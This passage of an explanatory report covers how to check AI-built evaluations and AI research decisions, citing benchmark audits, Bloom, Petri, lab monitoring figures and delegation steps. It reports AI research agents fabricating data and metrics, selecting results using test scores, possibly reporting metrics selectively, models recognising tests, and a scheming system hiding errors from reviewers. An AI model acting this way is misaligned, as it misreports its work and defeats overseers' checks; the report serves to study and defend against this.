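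Even careful people make mistakes with evaluation methods, so their error rate is a useful comparison for AI work. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that gives a model a description of a bug in a real program and checks the repair with hidden tests. In 2024, software engineers working with OpenAI reviewed 1,699 problems from an older version, with three engineers reviewing each problem, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of those 500 problems, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

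They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct repairs. For example, one test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a repair that used any other name failed. In 18.8%, the tests were too broad and required things the description had left out. One problem described a single bug, but its tests covered three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

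These 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Small differences between leading models were therefore weak evidence about their coding ability. The audit probably missed tests that accept wrong repairs, because OpenAI looked only at problems that o3 often failed, and models are more likely to pass problems with such tests.

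A checker who finds faults in an AI-built evaluation should compare their frequency with a rate like this one instead of expecting none. AI systems may also choose measures for no good reason. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested this on The AI Scientist v2 and a similar system, Agent Laboratory. They invented a task so that the systems could not have seen it in training. The task was to learn a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes.

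In one experiment, Luo and colleagues had each system pick four of 20 datasets, which had random names and appeared in random order. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. When the best known score was listed beside each dataset, The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five levels of difficulty, compared with 18.0% without the scores. It may have favored datasets on which it was easy to succeed, or taken a high score as a sign of a good dataset. Either way, a method would have looked better on the datasets it chose than on a balanced selection.

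Luo and colleagues also offered two equally reasonable measures of accuracy. One gave more weight to sequences with many different shapes, and the other to those with many different colours. They then added wrong labels that lowered one measure or the other. A system that was choosing the more flattering measure would have favoured whichever one had not been lowered. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mostly on which measure the instructions listed first. When the shape measure came first, it reported only that one in all 20 runs. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs and left out the colour measure in the other three. Those three were among the ten runs in which the wrong labels had lowered the colour measure, and it was never left out in the ten in which they had lowered the shape measure. This pattern is consistent with selective reporting, but a difference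 of three runs could easily be chance. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs and used others instead, some of which it had made up.

Both systems ran on models that are now old, so these rates are a poor guide to current models. A checker can still use the method by shuffling a list of datasets or measures, running the system again and seeing whether its choice changes. If the choice changes, the system's stated reasons don't explain it.

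### Control cases

Suppose an AI system has built an evaluation for detecting models that deceive their users. A checker tests it on 20 models that were deliberately made deceptive and 20 that were not. The evaluation flags 17 of the first group and 3 of the second, so it detects 85% of the deceptive models and wrongly flags 15% of the others.

This looks good, but half of the control models had the fault. If only 5% of real models have it, the results for 1,000 models would on average be:

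| | With the fault | Without the fault | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 42.5 | 142.5 | 185 |
| Not flagged | 7.5 | 807.5 | 815 |
| All models | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 42.5 of the 185 flags, or about 23%, are right. An unflagged model is sound 99% of the time, so a clean result is much more trustworthy than a flag. Someone who simply counted flags would also think that 18.5% of models were deceptive. The checker can correct this figure with the error rates from the control cases:

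(0.185 − 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.05.

Twenty models of each kind are too few to estimate these rates precisely. The 95% confidence intervals are 62% to 97% for detection and 3% to 38% for false alarms. The share of flags that are correct would be 8% at the worst ends of both intervals and 61% at the best ends.

For half of the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 4.5%. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, the checker would need to test about 66 sound models without a single false flag. When a fault is rare, extra sound models are therefore usually more useful than extra faulty ones. They are also easier to obtain, provided they really are sound.

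*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is a tool that builds an evaluation from a person's description of a behaviour. Language models work out what the behaviour involves, invent scenarios and play the user in conversations with the model under test. A judge model then scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

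For control cases, Gupta and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 3.7 to show one of ten quirks, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. Bloom ran 50 conversations with each and clearly separated the two for every quirk except self-promotion. Gupta and colleagues read the self-promotion conversations and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one. The control case was at fault, so a checker should read some transcripts before concluding that the evaluation failed.

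An explicit instruction probably produces a more obvious quirk than training does by accident, so nine out of ten may overstate how well Bloom detects real faults. The result also depends on which model plays the user. On a quirk called "increasing pep", the scores of the quirky model and the ordinary one differed by about 6 points with most models in that role, but by only about 1 with GPT-5. If an AI system changes one of the models inside an evaluation, the checker needs to repeat the control cases.

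Control cases can also show that a measure captures something other than its name suggests. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), which Chen and colleagues used as an independent test, an auditor model acts out a short scenario with the model under test, and a judge model scores the conversation. In one study, Anthropic's researchers measured how often models that discovered wrongdoing in a fictional organisation reported it without being asked. As controls, they added scenarios in which the organisation did nothing wrong, such as dumping clean water in the ocean, which the files said was safe. Models still sometimes tried to report the organisation, though less often. The reporting rate therefore partly measures how models respond to a suspicious-sounding story.

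### An independent measure

On four *TasteVal* tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the metric and gave the models no validation set, validation scores or scoring function. The models built their own tests, which Jaffe and Sherburn could check independently against the hidden score.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier with the metric | Compute multiplier without it | Share kept (95% CI) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
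| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% (19–104%) |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% (13–110%) |

Both confidence intervals include 100%, so neither drop is statistically significant. The experts kept the metric, so the multipliers for models without it probably understate how those models would compare with people who also lacked it.

According to Jaffe and Sherburn, both models built their own tests in almost every run, and Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. The tests that Opus 4.5 made from its training data were often misleading, probably because they shared the peculiarities of that data, as in the cookie notice example. Opus 5.0 lost a similar share of its efficiency, even though its approach sounds better, and four tasks are too few to show whether its tests helped.

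In practice, the checker can often make a few trusted measurements, such as having people grade some outputs or running a method at full scale. If ten submissions are scored by both the trusted measurement and the system's own test, the correlation between the scores would have to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. Several of the ten should be among the system's best, because late in a project the system needs its test to rank the top few submissions, and a test that easily separates good submissions from terrible ones may still fail to do that. Bowkis and colleagues emphasise that trusted measurements are often unavailable in alignment research.

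When a language model does the scoring, the simplest independent check is to compare its scores with human labels. Gupta and colleagues finished Bloom's judging instructions first, then labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared the labels with the scores of 11 judge models. Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the labels, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92, and picking the best of 11 judges on the same transcripts slightly inflates the estimate. Agreement was strongest for very low and very high scores, which is reassuring because Bloom counts scores of 7 and above.

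These labels show that the judge reads transcripts much as the researchers do, but not that the scenarios resemble real use. To check the whole tool, Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to measure how much four Claude models favoured themselves when making decisions. Bloom ranked the models in the same order as an earlier Anthropic evaluation, which would happen by chance one time in 24. However, the examples they gave Bloom imitated the earlier evaluation, so the two measures were not fully independent.

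Anthropic checked Petri mainly by comparing models with each other. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, in all 25 combinations. When a judge scored the same transcripts twice, its two sets of scores typically had a correlation between 0.75 and 0.85, which limits how closely any two judges can be expected to agree. As a judge, GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did. Averaging over judges from several companies reduces this kind of bias, but not a bias that all the judges share. Anthropic says that the scores are informative for comparing models but rarely useful in absolute terms, and advises users to check the judge against transcripts they have reviewed themselves. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so a consistent error in the judge would recur in each of those assessments.

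A second evaluation can also help when the first produces many false alarms. In the example of the 1,000 models, suppose another evaluation with the same error rates is run on the 185 flagged models. It would flag about 36 of the 42.5 faulty ones and 21 of the 142.5 sound ones, so 63% of the models flagged twice would have the fault. This assumes the two evaluations make unrelated mistakes. If they use the same judge model, many of the false alarms will be the same and the gain will be smaller.

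### Leaked answers

An AI system that picks a well-known public benchmark may pick one whose answers were in the tested models' training data. OpenAI suspected this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that had seemed almost impossible. One problem required a parameter that wasn't in its description, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning the software version that introduced the parameter.

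OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to draw out what they remembered. Each model could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where the same method had found fewer and milder leaks. Scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark too.

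A checker can make impossible scores easier to spot by using test data with a known maximum score. Luo and colleagues reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in their test data, so a system that had learned the hidden rule perfectly would score 80% or 70%. They found no sign that either of the two systems they tested had trained on the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 reported scores above 97% in four of its 20 runs. In these runs it had used only part of the supplied data or made up new data, and its papers did not always disclose this.

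A ceiling catches only scores above it. Agent Laboratory also made up a dataset in one run, but its score of 66% was below the 70% ceiling, so only a look at its code revealed the made-up data. A checker should also confirm which data the final score came from.

Information can also leak in the other direction, when the tested model detects that it is in a test and behaves better than usual. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a research agent that names a file `scheming_test.py` where the tested model can see it. They think a human researcher would be unlikely to do this, and models may also detect clues too subtle for a human reviewer to look for.

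Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tried to make simulated conversations more realistic by rewriting the scenario descriptions and adding a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for revision. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47.3% in signs that Claude models had recognised a test. The developers worked from cases where a model wrote that it was being tested, and they have no firm evidence about models that notice without writing it down.

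As a side effect of the changes, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because they overlooked the temptations planted in the scenarios. The developers had moved these temptations to later in the conversation and surrounded them with routine material. They found this explanation by reading transcripts. The scores alone would have made the models seem better behaved. This is another reason to repeat the control cases after every change, even one that fixes a real fault.

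### Fixing the measure in advance

Suppose a system runs 20 versions of an experiment that are all equally good, so that their scores differ only by chance, and reports the best one. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of n runs lies on average

n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

standard deviations above the true mean. Here φ(x) is the probability density at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a single run scores below x.

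| Number of runs | Average excess of the best, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

If the loss in the sample project varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of 20 changes with no real effect would seem to lower it by about 0.019. A reader who knew about only that run would often take it for a real improvement, because about 40% of the time at least one of 20 such runs lands more than 1.96 standard deviations below the mean.

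The same thing happens when a system scores one method on 20 measures and reports the most favourable. Measures of the same thing are usually correlated, which reduces the effect. If every pair had a correlation of 0.75, the average excess would be 0.93 standard deviations, about half the excess for uncorrelated measures. To correct for either kind of selection, a checker has to know how many runs and measures the system tried.

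Luo and colleagues tested whether their two systems select results in this way. They collected 20 projects with five candidate results each. In each project, the same candidate scored best on the training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test scores, so that this candidate had the worst test score. Each system chose among the candidates ten times per project.

| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
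| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

Reversing the test scores affected both systems, so both must have been using them, and The AI Scientist v2 relied on them heavily. The experiment doesn't show how much this inflates results in an ordinary project, where validation and test scores usually agree. In any case, a developer can easily prevent it by hiding the test scores from the part of the system that chooses which results to pursue.

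The checker can prevent most other selection by having the system commit to its measure before the first result, much as Kanke had agents register thresholds in *rTaste*. The record should name the dataset, the measure, the number of runs and the rule for choosing a winner, and the system must not be able to edit the record. If the system later has a good reason to change its measure, it can add a dated note explaining why and report the results on both measures.

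Someone also has to compare the record with what the system does. *RIDAR* (2026) gives this job to a second model, which follows a research agent as it works. The second model keeps a separate entry for each plan, experiment and claim, and reports a violation as soon as it has enough evidence to decide. The instructions define a violation as any behaviour that "widens the gap between apparent success and actual validity". This definition covers honest mistakes as well as cheating, which suits a checker who mainly wants to know whether to believe the result.

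### The held-out test

A held-out test shows when a submission won only because the validation questions happened to suit it, but it doesn't correct for lucky random seeds. Suppose the system trains 20 models by the same method, each with a different seed, and picks the best. That model may really be better than the other 19, and a held-out test will confirm it. But the method is no better than the average of the 20 models. To judge the method, a checker has to train new models with new seeds and average their held-out scores.

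The evaluation itself also needs held-out cases. If the checker uses 40 control models to find and repair the evaluation's faults, good results on the same 40 may only mean that the repairs fit those models. The checker could use half for repairs and keep the rest for a single final test. Gupta and colleagues took a similar precaution by labelling their transcripts only after finishing the judge's instructions.

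### What the auditor needs to see

Most of these checks can't be done with only the finished paper. Luo and colleagues measured how much difference the other files make. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, to identify the faulty ones.

| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code as well |
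| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection after seeing results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the paper alone was almost useless. For leaked data, this is partly because of the study's design. The two systems had not leaked any test data, so Luo and colleagues added the fault by hand to the code and logs, where a reader of the paper could hardly have noticed it.

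With all the files, the auditor found 78.3% of the faults but also flagged 30.0% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a given fault, only about 22% of the projects flagged for it would actually have it. A newer model would probably do better, but a journal or laboratory that relied on such an auditor would still need a person to check each flagged project.

Logs are useful only if the auditor can find things in them. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tested this with 50 research claims from each of three systems. Auditing models were more accurate with DiscoveryAgent's logs than with those of Kosmos, another research system, or those of a simple coding agent that left everything in one unstructured folder. DiscoveryAgent's developers ran this comparison themselves on a single dataset, so it is only moderate evidence for their way of organising logs. The developers of many other systems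 may not publish enough for an audit. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites work showing that reports of agent evaluations often omit costs, details of the program that ran the agent and information needed to reproduce the results.

One of the errors in the *DiscoveryAgent* test was that the coding agent used the same validation set to choose its model and to calculate the final score, which makes the score too high. Its final report left out an earlier warning about this, and all three auditors missed the omission. Comparing each claim in a report with the files is a poor way to find something the report doesn't mention. An auditor has a better chance of finding it by listing the decisions that affect the score, such as which data the system used to choose its model, and looking for each one in both the logs and the report.

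## Setting how much to check as the AI decides more

No institution can apply all of these checks to every decision. An expert needs days to grade one project in depth, and an agent can make dozens of choices in a single run. How much to check depends on which decisions people have handed over to the AI, because a coding error may spoil one experiment, while a badly chosen research question can waste every experiment in the project.

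### Five steps of delegation

An institution can hand over research decisions to an AI in five steps, each giving the AI a kind of decision that people made at the step before.

| Step | What people still decide | Check that applies | What stops working |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI executes a plan | The question, the experiment, the measure and the meaning of the result | Rerunning the work and comparing it with the plan | Reading all the code, once agents write more than people can read |
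| The AI proposes options | Which option to run | Comparing the proposals with ones from other people or models | Judging the list by itself, since it doesn't show what is missing |
| The AI chooses within a fixed goal | The goal, the measure and the budget | A held-out score and a random sample of the rejected options | Approving every choice before it runs |
| The AI chooses the measure | The question and what to do with the answer | Control cases and an independent measure | Relying on the system's own score |
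| The AI sets the agenda | Total spending, release, and when to end the programme | Expert comparison of agendas, and results that may take years | Checking the work against a goal that people set |

In the sample project, at the first step, a person tells the agent to give all nine languages equal shares. At the second, the agent suggests equal shares, a spam filter or repeating the Zulu pages more often, and the person picks one. At the third, the agent has 40 hours to lower the average loss by any method it chooses. At the fourth, it also decides whether the languages should count equally. At the fifth, it might conclude that training text isn't worth studying and spend the 40 hours on the model's design.

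These steps apply to single decisions more than to whole projects. Suppose an agent at the first step finds that the Zulu test file is corrupted, drops it and reports the average of the other eight languages. This changes the measure, a decision nobody gave the agent. A checker who assumed the agent was only executing a plan would compare the code with the plan, find a small repair and probably approve it.

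An agent that is only meant to propose options is in effect choosing them if the team accepts its top suggestion 98 times out of 100. Its suggestions may be excellent, or people may have stopped reading them. The team can find out by occasionally putting a known weak option at the top of the list and seeing whether anyone rejects it before it runs.

### What laboratories delegate today

In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a risk assessment of agents inside four leading AI laboratories. As Kanke notes in *rTaste*, METR found no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. This suggests none had openly reached the fifth step, though agents may influence an agenda without anyone formally relying on them.

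Four months later, OpenAI similarly reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that people still choose what the company researches and which findings deserve more work, and that they control when it scales up, pauses or releases a system. OpenAI also announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A task of that length usually involves choices about what to try next, so it probably includes some delegation at the third step.

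OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research work defined by Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens. This is weak evidence about who makes the decisions, because a decision takes few words. An agent could write "drop the filter and spend the remaining hours on the language mix" in one line and then produce thousands of lines of code to carry it out, so planning would be a tiny share of its tokens even if it had made every decision.

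OpenAI's figures on human intervention are more informative. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The figures also don't separate corrections of poor research decisions from fixes for technical problems.

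Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. As Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* (2026), the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL3, the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of the work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so more than 64% was at AL3.

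"Leads" describes how much of a task the AI completes, regardless of who made the research decisions. An agent that builds a dataset from a one-sentence request could count as leading even if people chose the question, the experiment and the measure. The 26% therefore doesn't mean that Claude makes about a quarter of Anthropic's research decisions. AL5 is closer to the fifth step of delegation. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) describes AL5 as a system that identifies a problem, determines what work it requires, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it without human involvement.

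Anthropic's own models also made the ratings. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal documents and messages from July and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the most specific level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated it. Separating the two jobs doesn't remove a bias that both models share. For example, if a researcher settles the plan in a conversation and the agent writes up the work, both models may give the agent too much credit because they see only the written record.

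Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. A fairly small human check would help. If staff rated a random 100 of the 378 specific categories, and each category counted equally, their estimate of the share that Claude leads would have a margin of error of about 7 points, which is enough to show whether 26% is roughly right. Outside evaluators could do this check. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), Anthropic says it plans to bring them in to monitor such figures, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

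METR has since studied about 11 weeks of data from inside Anthropic and interviewed employees, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI explained much of the change. It cautioned that the acceleration might not extend to messier tasks that are harder to grade. In a response that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He also accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

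These reports suggest that laboratories delegate a great deal at the first three steps and leave decisions about agendas and budgets to people. They contain little about the fourth step. No published figure shows how often an agent chooses or changes the measure of success, which is probably the most useful number a laboratory could add.

### When people can't read everything

Even at the first step, people can no longer read everything. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. If reviewing an agent's work took a third as long as the work itself, people would have no time left for anything else. Human review has become the main constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026).

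Anthropic relies on automated monitoring to decide what people look at. A monitor screens every agent action before it happens, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reads transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. People see about 50 of those. Business Today reports that this system flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. People therefore see about one transcript in every one to two million.

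This kind of review suits dangerous actions, which the monitors are meant to detect. They are unlikely to flag a poor choice of experiment. The 50 cases are also the highest-priority ones, so they can't be used to estimate how common problems are among unflagged transcripts. People have to check a random sample to estimate that.

Suppose they check a random share f of the decisions and recognise a bad one with probability d when they see it. Any particular bad decision then has a chance fd of coming to light and a chance 1 − fd of escaping. If these chances are independent and there are b bad decisions, the probability of finding at least one is

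1 − (1 − fd)ᵇ.

With f = 0.1 and d = 0.7, this is 1 − 0.93¹⁰ = 52% for ten bad decisions but only 7% for one.

| Share checked, if reviewers recognise 70% of bad decisions | 1 bad decision | 3 bad decisions | 10 bad decisions | 30 bad decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 7% | 20% | 52% | 89% |
| 30% | 21% | 51% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 100% | 70% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A reviewer who misses 30% of the bad decisions they check would need to check 37% of all decisions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten bad ones. If there is only one bad decision, checking everything gives a 70% chance of finding it, so no amount of sampling can reach 95%. A second reviewer who also checks everything and makes independent errors would raise the chance to 91%.

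An audit can find one bad decision and still miss others. In the example with ten bad decisions and a 10% sample, the audit finds 0.7 of them on average, so at least nine usually remain. A checker who finds a bad decision should therefore look at similar ones, especially later decisions that depended on the same mistake.

The formula overestimates the chance of finding a bad decision if the bad decisions resemble one another. Suppose reviewers always recognise 70% of the kinds of mistake and never recognise the rest. If all ten bad decisions are of the same kind, the chance of finding at least one falls from 52% to 46%, and even checking every decision can't raise it above 70%. Bad decisions are likely to be alike when a single model makes all the decisions, since it may repeat the same error throughout a project.

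The checker can estimate d, the share of bad decisions that reviewers notice, by planting bad decisions among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. This share will differ from step to step. A reviewer may notice most departures from a plan but very few badly chosen questions, and d will be near zero for a mistake that the whole field shares.

Random audits are better at measuring how often a system makes bad decisions. Suppose people check 40 of 400 decisions and find three bad ones. If reviewers catch 70% of the bad decisions they check, the estimated rate is 3/40 ÷ 0.7 = 10.7%, or about 43 bad decisions among the 400. The 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 2% to 29%, and the calculation assumes that reviewers never mistake a good decision for a bad one. Still, a laboratory that repeated the audit every month would eventually have an estimate for each step of delegation.

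A random sample can also reveal bad decisions that targeted review misses. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them bad, and a monitor flags 150 for human review, including 35 of the bad ones. The 850 unflagged decisions include the other 15. Checking a random tenth of those 850 gives about an 80% chance of finding at least one bad decision. Without this sample, the laboratory would have no evidence that its monitor had missed any.

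### Decisions that always need a review

A 7% chance of catching a single bad decision is acceptable if the decision wastes an hour, but not if it releases a dangerous model. Some decisions therefore need a fixed review point, where the system must stop until a person approves.

When a bad decision would waste only money, a laboratory can calculate where to put these review points. Suppose a review takes $200 of an expert's time, one decision in ten is bad, and the expert recognises 70% of the bad ones. The review then stops a bad decision 7% of the time, so it is worthwhile if a bad decision would waste more than $200/0.07, or about $2,900. By this rule, no single decision in a typical *TasteVal* run would need a review, since a whole run with the best model cost $282, but the design of a month-long training run would easily justify one. The calculation leaves out delays and good ideas that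 reviewers wrongly reject, both of which raise the threshold.

Early decisions need more attention than the resources they use would suggest, because later work depends on them. If the Researcher in the sample project picks a misleading validation set in the first hour, a review at that point would leave almost no work to redo. An audit that finds the fault after 40 hours may be just as accurate, but the project will have already used up its budget.

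Irreversible decisions need a review in advance because finding a mistake later doesn't undo it. These decisions include releasing a model, deleting the only copy of some data, and looking at a held-out test, which can't serve as an unseen test again.

In the sample project, the review points might come:

- before the first run, for the question and the measure;
- before the system changes the measure or drops any data from it;
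- before one idea uses more than a quarter of the hours;
- before the system opens the held-out test.

The limit on hours should apply to all experiments on an idea combined. If it applied to each experiment separately, a system could use most of the budget on many small runs without reaching a review point. Decisions to abandon an idea seldom qualify for a fixed review, because stopping uses no resources. They should still be in the random sample, because a good idea dropped too early produces no bad result for anyone to notice.

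### The record an audit needs

A reviewer who arrives a week later can judge a decision only from what somebody wrote down at the time. The record for one experiment in the sample project might look like this:

| Entry | Example | Mistake it can expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Options considered | Equal shares; shares by amount of text; equal shares with a spam filter | A better option that the system knew about and rejected for a poor reason |
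| Prediction | 70% chance that equal shares lower the average loss by at least 0.02 | An explanation that the system made up after seeing the result |
| Outcome | The loss fell by 0.013, so the predicted event didn't occur | A failure that the final report leaves out |
| Changes of plan | Fewer repetitions of the Zulu pages after run 2, because the Zulu loss had started to rise | A new goal or measure that nobody approved |
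| All runs | Four, including one crash and one repeat with a new seed | A lucky result picked from many attempts |

The system should record the options and the prediction before the run starts, and it must not be able to edit them later. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a system built this way that studies how well navigation methods for four-legged robots work in new simulated settings. Its developers wanted to stop a common fault, in which an automated research system keeps making small improvements to its score and no longer tests the hypotheses behind the experiments. For each experiment, the system fills in a fixed-format card with the prediction and the outcome. The card can't be changed, so the system can't rewrite a hypothesis that turned out to be false.

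The developers also restricted the subagents to mechanical work. Only one component, called kkanbu, may make subjective judgements, and it bases them on a structured record of the user's research preferences. A checker therefore knows where to look for most of the judgements. But the user has still delegated to kkanbu choices that they would otherwise have made themselves. The user could check kkanbu by ranking a random sample of proposals before seeing its ranking.

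The evidence that the cards help is thin. The study's abstract reports that the system found an overlooked bottleneck, revived an approach the project had given up, and disproved one of its own hypotheses. One would hope for results like these, and the revived approach shows why the record should include decisions to abandon an idea. But the abstract reports no comparison with the same system without cards, so the findings might have come from the model, the restricted subagents or kkanbu.

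Even if cards can't be altered, some may be missing. If a system could run an experiment before creating its card, it could record only its successes. The program that assigns processor time can prevent this by refusing to start a job without a card. A checker can then compare the number of cards with the number of jobs, without reading either.

Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, combine a record with fixed review points. Their framework is for checking large numbers of AI-produced results, mostly by software, and it leaves a person four decisions:

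1. Before the checks begin, the person states the claims and what would count as confirming them. Nobody can change the list of claims after that without approval.
2. After the software has checked the claims, the person reviews how it interpreted any ambiguous wording.
3. An auditor, which may be an AI, then lists every way in which the checks differ from the original claims. For each difference, the person decides whether to try again, accept it with a label, amend the claim or stop.
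4. At the end, the person accepts or rejects the verdicts and confirms any doubtful entries in the record of who decided what.

If the auditor finds a serious difference, such as a check that tested a different statement, the audit stops until the person decides what to do. The auditor must also report small changes that an agent might make without comment, such as loosening a tolerance or adding an assumption. The final record quotes the exchanges in which the research changed direction and lists what the person and the AI each contributed. Eigner and colleagues chose not to calculate the AI's overall share of the work, because one conceptual correction and thousands of lines of code can't be measured in the same unit.

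They tried the software checks on two mathematical claims. One was that the largest value of x·e⁻ˣ, for x of at least 0, is 0.37. The maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. The system refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one, then left the person to say which the author had meant. If it had been allowed to choose the reading itself, it could have reported either result alone.

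This shows that the method can handle an ambiguous claim, but not that the whole framework works. Eigner and colleagues did not run the audit or produce the record of who decided what in this example, and they have not measured how many errors the framework finds or how much time it saves. The same AI wrote the input for all the mathematical tools, so it could have misread a claim the same way each time. They suggest having a different model or a person repeat the audit on a sample.

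The framework fits the first three steps of delegation best, because it assumes that a person states the claims at the start. When the AI sets the agenda, that person would be approving a list of claims they hadn't written. None of the four decisions is about which experiment to run next, so a laboratory would also need random audits of those choices.

### When to check less

A good record can justify checking a smaller share of decisions, but building one takes many clean audits. If reviewers recognise 70% of the bad decisions they check, they have to check 85 decisions at random and find nothing wrong to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% are bad. If they check 10% of decisions, the system has to make about 850 to provide those 85 checks. Opus 5.5 proposed 24 experiments per run in *TasteVal*, so this would take about 35 projects of that size, and more if the decisions within a project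 tend to be good or bad together.

Those 85 audits are evidence only about the step at which the system made the audited decisions. A system that chooses experiments well for a given measure may still choose measures badly. The *TasteVal* runs without a metric are tentative evidence of this. A laboratory that moves a system up a step should go back to checking most of its decisions, and reduce the share again only as clean audits accumulate.

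The team should do the same when it replaces the model, since the earlier audits were of a system it no longer uses. New models now arrive every few months, so a small team may never collect 85 clean audits of the same one. It can reach 85 sooner by checking a larger share of decisions, pooling results with other teams that use the same model for similar work, or testing the new model on old decisions whose outcomes the team knows but the model could not have seen.

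## Checking work that reviewers cannot judge unaided

An audit works only if reviewers can recognise bad decisions, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that reviewers will fail to do so for some of the most important decisions in safety research. They consider a laboratory where each generation of AI agents helps to study the next. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, the laboratory releases the new agents, which then help to assess their successors. A mistake in one assessment can therefore cause mistakes in later ones.

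Bowkis and colleagues think that such a programme could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment even if every agent is trying to do good research. A system that chose badly on purpose would be harder still to check, because it could put its errors where reviewers are least likely to look. The argument has four premises:

1. Safety research has to rely on proxies.
2. Human judgement about what some of these proxies show is systematically wrong.
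3. Training agents to win approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
4. Different studies share errors, so a large body of evidence is weaker than it looks.

### When a direct test would be dangerous

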